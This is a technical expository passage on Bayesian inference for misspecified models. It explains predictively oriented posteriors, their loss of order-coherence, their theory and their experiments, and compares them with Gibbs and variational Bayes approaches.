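In *Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction* (2021), Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues had used the same kind of posterior for economic and financial series, also with η = 1. They approximated it with the closest distribution of a simple form, such as one that treats the parameters as independent normal variables, instead of using particles. In a test with four parameters, the forecasts were almost as good as those from the exact posterior.

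Their experiments show the benefit of updating with the score a user cares about. In one simulation of financial returns, the model was wrong about how volatility changes. Updating with a score for the lowest tenth of returns gave an average loss of 0.334 on that score, compared with 0.375 for updating with the log score. But this update fit the lower tail better by fitting the upper tail worse. On the corresponding score for the highest tenth, its loss was 0.730, compared with 0.251 for the log-score update.

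Unlike Sinha Roy and colleagues, Frazier and colleagues define the best θ by the limit of the ordinary expected score. They also assume that the average score converges to a nonrandom function. The thermometer example violates this assumption because its average loss depends on X_0. Their posterior would still concentrate at X_0, since it uses the same sum of losses, but this result would not follow from their theorem.

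They also compared their method with others retrospectively on 4,227 daily series from the M4 forecasting competition. The task was to give a 95% interval for the next value. The loss was the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, and their method used the same loss for its updates. It ranked 11th of 12 by average loss and sixth by median loss. It was best on 858 series, more than any other method except one, which was best on 2,060.

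Frazier and colleagues consider the number of wins the fairer measure because they fitted each series separately. But that count doesn't show how badly a method does on the series it loses, and a forecaster who needs reliable intervals for every series would care about the average. They used the same type of model for all 4,227 series, a mixture of autoregressions that look back only one step, while most competing methods used richer models. Updating with the right loss finds good parameters within a model, but it can't make the model represent patterns it is too simple to capture.

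## A score applied to the averaged forecast

A mixture of simple models can sometimes capture a pattern that none of them captures alone. Suppose one model always gives probability 0.9 to the outcome 1, another always gives it 0.1, and 1s make up 60% of a long series. Neither model matches that frequency, but a mixture with weight 0.625 on the first forecasts exactly 0.6.

Bayes' theorem does not produce this mixture. After 60 ones and 40 zeros, the odds favour the first model by 9²⁰ to 1, or about 10¹⁹ to 1, so the forecast is almost exactly 0.9. That forecast has an expected log loss of 0.984 per observation, compared with 0.673 for a forecast of 0.6. The predictively oriented (PrO) posterior of McLatchie and colleagues is designed to produce the mixture.

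### The objective

For a distribution Q over parameter values, let P_Q be the average of their forecasts, weighted by Q. The PrO posterior is the Q that minimises

η Σ S(P_Q, x_i) + KL(Q‖π).

The Gibbs posterior minimises the same expression with the average score E_Q[S(P_θ, x_i)] in place of S(P_Q, x_i). McLatchie and colleagues write the weight η as λ_n/n, where n is the number of observations. Setting λ_n = n gives each observation a weight of 1, but they use a λ_n of about √n in their theory and most of their experiments.

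For any fixed Q, the first term is a sum over observations, so their order does not matter. But the sum is not linear in Q, because the score of an averaged forecast differs from the average of the separate scores. For an even mixture in the rain model, these were 0.693 and 0.916. How much a model helps therefore depends on what the rest of the mixture forecasts.

With the log score, the minimiser satisfies

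Q(θ) ∝ π(θ) exp(η Σ p_θ(x_i)/P_Q(x_i)).

Unlike the Gibbs formula, this equation has Q on both sides, so it must be solved for the posterior. For the 60 ones and 40 zeros, with an even prior, the solution gives the first model a weight of 0.623 if η = 1 and 0.608 if η = √100/100 = 0.1. The averaged forecasts are then 0.598 and 0.587, both close to the true frequency.

### Updating in stages fails

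Now take only two observations, a 1 and then a 0. By symmetry, a single update on both leaves the weight on the first model at 0.5. Updating on one at a time gives a different answer:

| Method | After the 1 | After the 1, then the 0 | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs posterior, η = 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| PrO posterior, η = 1 | 0.757 | 0.426 | 0.500 |
| PrO posterior, η = 1/√2 | 0.702 | 0.452 | 0.500 |

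The last row uses the paper's √n scaling for n = 2 and keeps the same rate at both stages. If the rate instead falls from 1 to 1/√2 when the second observation arrives, the staged weight ends at 0.5005. That near-agreement is a coincidence, since the same procedure ends at 0.520 for models that forecast 0.8 and 0.2.

The discrepancy follows from the equation for Q. With η = 1, an observation changes the log odds by the difference between the two models' probabilities for it, divided by the updated mixture's probability for it. After the first stage, the mixture's probability of a 1 is 0.705, so the change is 0.8/0.705 = 1.134. After the second, its probability of a 0 is 0.559, so the change is −0.8/0.559 = −1.431, which does not cancel the first. A single update evaluates both observations at the final mixture, where each outcome has probability 0.5, so the changes are 1.6 and −1.6 and they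 cancel.

The influence of the first observation should therefore change when the second arrives, but someone who has kept only the weight 0.757 cannot recalculate that influence. McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge that their posterior is generally not a coherent update in the sense of Bissiri and colleagues, because the old posterior and the new observation are not enough to find the new posterior. As with a changing learning rate, the analyst has to recompute the posterior from the prior and all the data.

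### What the theory guarantees

The main theorem assumes independent data and a score that is convex in the forecast. The average score must also approach its expected value at a known rate, uniformly over all mixtures. For bounded scores, this rate is log(n)/√n. The log score needs further restrictions. The prior has to put enough weight near good parameter values, and λ_n grows like √n, up to logarithmic factors. The results depend on how wrong the model is:

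- If one parameter value is exactly right, the PrO forecast's expected excess loss is larger than the Gibbs forecast's by at most a multiple of log(n)/√n.
- If some mixture forecasts better than every single value, the PrO posterior has a strictly lower expected loss than the Gibbs posterior once n is large enough. Its forecasts approach those of the best mixture.
- If some mixture reproduces the true distribution exactly, the PrO forecasts converge to the truth, and with the log score their prediction intervals have the right coverage in large samples.

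McLatchie and colleagues stress that the second result holds for finite samples, but the required sample size depends on how much the best mixture improves on the best single value, which the analyst does not know. The theorem's Gibbs posterior also uses the falling weight λ_n/n, so it isn't order-coherent either. In large samples, the comparison should still hold for a coherent Gibbs posterior with fixed η, because under the usual conditions that posterior concentrates on the same best single value.

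When the model is right, the bound on the parameter's estimation error shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. McLatchie and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the √n scaling, which has the same effect on bounds for Gibbs posteriors.

Mixing also cannot correct every fault. A mixture of normal distributions with variance 1 always has a variance of at least 1, so if the data have a variance below 1, no choice of Q will reproduce their distribution.

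### Experiments

In one simulation, McLatchie and colleagues scattered 1,000 points over a square and labelled them 0 in the top-left quarter, 1 in the bottom-right quarter, and by a coin toss in the other two. They fitted a logistic regression, which divides the square with one straight boundary. The Bayes posterior concentrated on a single diagonal boundary and was overconfident in the coin-toss quarters. An even mixture of a vertical and a horizontal boundary gives exactly the right probabilities everywhere, because the two boundaries give the same label in the first two quarters and opposite labels in the others. The PrO posterior came close to this mixture.

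*A hands-on introduction to predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, 2026) gives a similar example with 1,000 numbers, about 20% scattered around −2 and the rest around 2. The model is a single normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean. An ordinary Bayesian posterior would concentrate near 1.2, the overall average, whereas the PrO posterior has a peak near each centre.

The peaks are harder to interpret in real data. In a record of 5,988 golf putts, the PrO posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, and McLatchie and colleagues suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. But each putt either succeeds or fails, so two groups with different success curves produce the same distribution of results as one group with the average curve. These explanations cannot be distinguished if the record contains only distances and results. For house prices in 506 districts of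 Boston, the posterior again had two peaks, which reflected a cluster at $50,000 because the dataset recorded all higher prices as that value. The second peak improved forecasts of the recorded prices, but it reflects this cap as much as the housing market.

The largest experiment predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness and colour, with a weight of 1 per observation. The Bayesian prediction intervals were overconfident at nominal levels above 90%. The PrO intervals had much better coverage, and the PrO forecasts had a lower log loss in cross-validation.

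*Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* gives exact figures for a model of traffic flow on freeways in San Jose. The model estimates an unknown function from readings at some sensors and predicts the readings at others. The table shows the average log loss on the held-out sensors:

| Sensors used for training | Ordinary posterior | PrO posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 225 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
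| 250 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| 275 | 1.11 | 0.89 |

More data hardly helped the ordinary posterior but steadily improved the PrO posterior, as the theory predicts for a wrong model. The two gave almost identical average predictions, so the improvement came from better uncertainty estimates. The PrO method also improved the log loss on most of the 16 standard datasets tested in the same paper. It made little difference on two of them, where the ordinary model already fitted fairly well.

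Part of the advantage may come from tuning. The PrO method set its noise variance using the log loss on data reserved for tuning, while the ordinary method used marginal likelihood. The PrO method needs the separate data because fitting the variance and the mixture together would drive the variance towards zero.

### The case for keeping coherence

Without the order-coherence that Nicholls and colleagues treat as an axiom, two laboratories with the same data can disagree. If they update on the 1 and the 0 in opposite orders, one ends with a weight of 0.426 and the other with 0.574. Since the order is irrelevant under the models, at least one of these weights must reflect something other than the evidence.

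An argument by Bissiri and colleagues also applies to the PrO objective itself. They hold that if a distribution represents beliefs about θ, its loss must be the expected loss of θ, and they cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty. An expected loss is linear in the distribution, which rules out scoring the average forecast. They criticised an earlier cross-validation method for wrong models because it had little theory behind it and lacked coherence. Only the complaint about coherence applies to the PrO posterior, which has a substantial theory.

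McAlinn and Takanashi point to a related result in decision theory, that under certain axioms only Bayesian conditioning is dynamically consistent. Dynamic consistency roughly means that a person prefers the same plan before and after seeing the data. The result is a strong argument for Bayes' theorem when the analyst believes the probability model, but it gives less support to a Gibbs posterior whose loss corresponds to no likelihood, even though that posterior is order-coherent.

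*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) studies a different kind of coherence, which requires today's forecast to equal the average of the possible forecasts after the next observation, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The PrO posterior narrowly fails this test in the example with η = 1, even if the analyst recomputes it from all the data. After a single 1, the probability of another 1 is 0.705. This will become 0.804 if the next outcome is a 1 and 0.5 if it is a 0. The weighted average is 0.714, so the forecast can be expected to rise even before the next outcome is known. The paper defines the condition for a particular history, target and update, so a method can fail it in one case and satisfy it in another.

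### The case for giving it up

McLatchie and colleagues criticize coherent updating because, as data accumulate, a Bayes or Gibbs posterior usually concentrates on the best-fitting parameter value even if that value fits badly. They compare this with the Hubble tension, in which measurements contradict the expansion rate of the universe predicted by the standard model of cosmology. More such measurements would not make scientists more confident in any version of the model. The PrO posterior stays spread out in such cases and concentrates only when a single parameter value forecasts as well as any mixture of values.

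This is a good reason to reject the forecasts of a concentrated posterior, but it does not show that good forecasts require incoherent updating. The analyst could treat the mixing weight as an unknown parameter and apply Bayes' theorem to it. With a uniform prior on the weight, its posterior mean rises from 0.5 to 0.633 after a 1 and returns to 0.5 if a 0 follows. The order of the observations makes no difference, and if 60% of a long series are 1s, the posterior mean converges to 0.625.

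McLatchie and colleagues reply that such mixture models need priors for the number of components and their weights, and replace the original parameters with less interpretable ones. This is a serious practical objection when θ has many dimensions, but with two models and one unknown weight, the coherent method seems preferable.

One can also keep the coherent update and handle prediction separately. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) uses generalised Bayes within each candidate model, partly because it is coherent, and then compares the models by their averaged forecasts. This can find the best candidate, but selecting one model does not give the benefit of mixing them.

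### Coherence for groups of parameter values

McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, propose an approximation that restores part of what the original method lost. They replace the single parameter value with a group of m values and score the group's average forecast. This score is an ordinary loss on groups, and its expected value is linear in the distribution over them, so the result is a Gibbs posterior with a weight of mη on each observation. As m grows, the average distribution of one member approaches the PrO posterior.

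The approximation is meant to make computation easier, but it also makes updating order-coherent for the groups if η stays fixed. In the example with η = 1 and pairs of models, the average weight on the first model is 0.803 after the 1 and exactly 0.5 after the 0. To get 0.5, the analyst must remember the probability of every pair. If they keep only the 0.803 and treat the members of each pair as independent, the final weight is 0.393.

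The approximation also makes larger problems practical. In a study of crime in 85 French regions in the 1830s, even groups of 16 predicted held-out regions significantly better than the Bayes posterior. With groups of 256, a standard sampling method took about four hours to produce 4,000 draws, while a new method that updates the group's members in parallel took about two minutes. The paper also applied the approximation to measurements of neutrons scattered by calcium, where the Bayesian 68% interval contained only half of the observations. The PrO posterior gave a more realistic spread, and its range for one parameter, the softness of the nuclear surface, agreed closely with earlier physical estimates.
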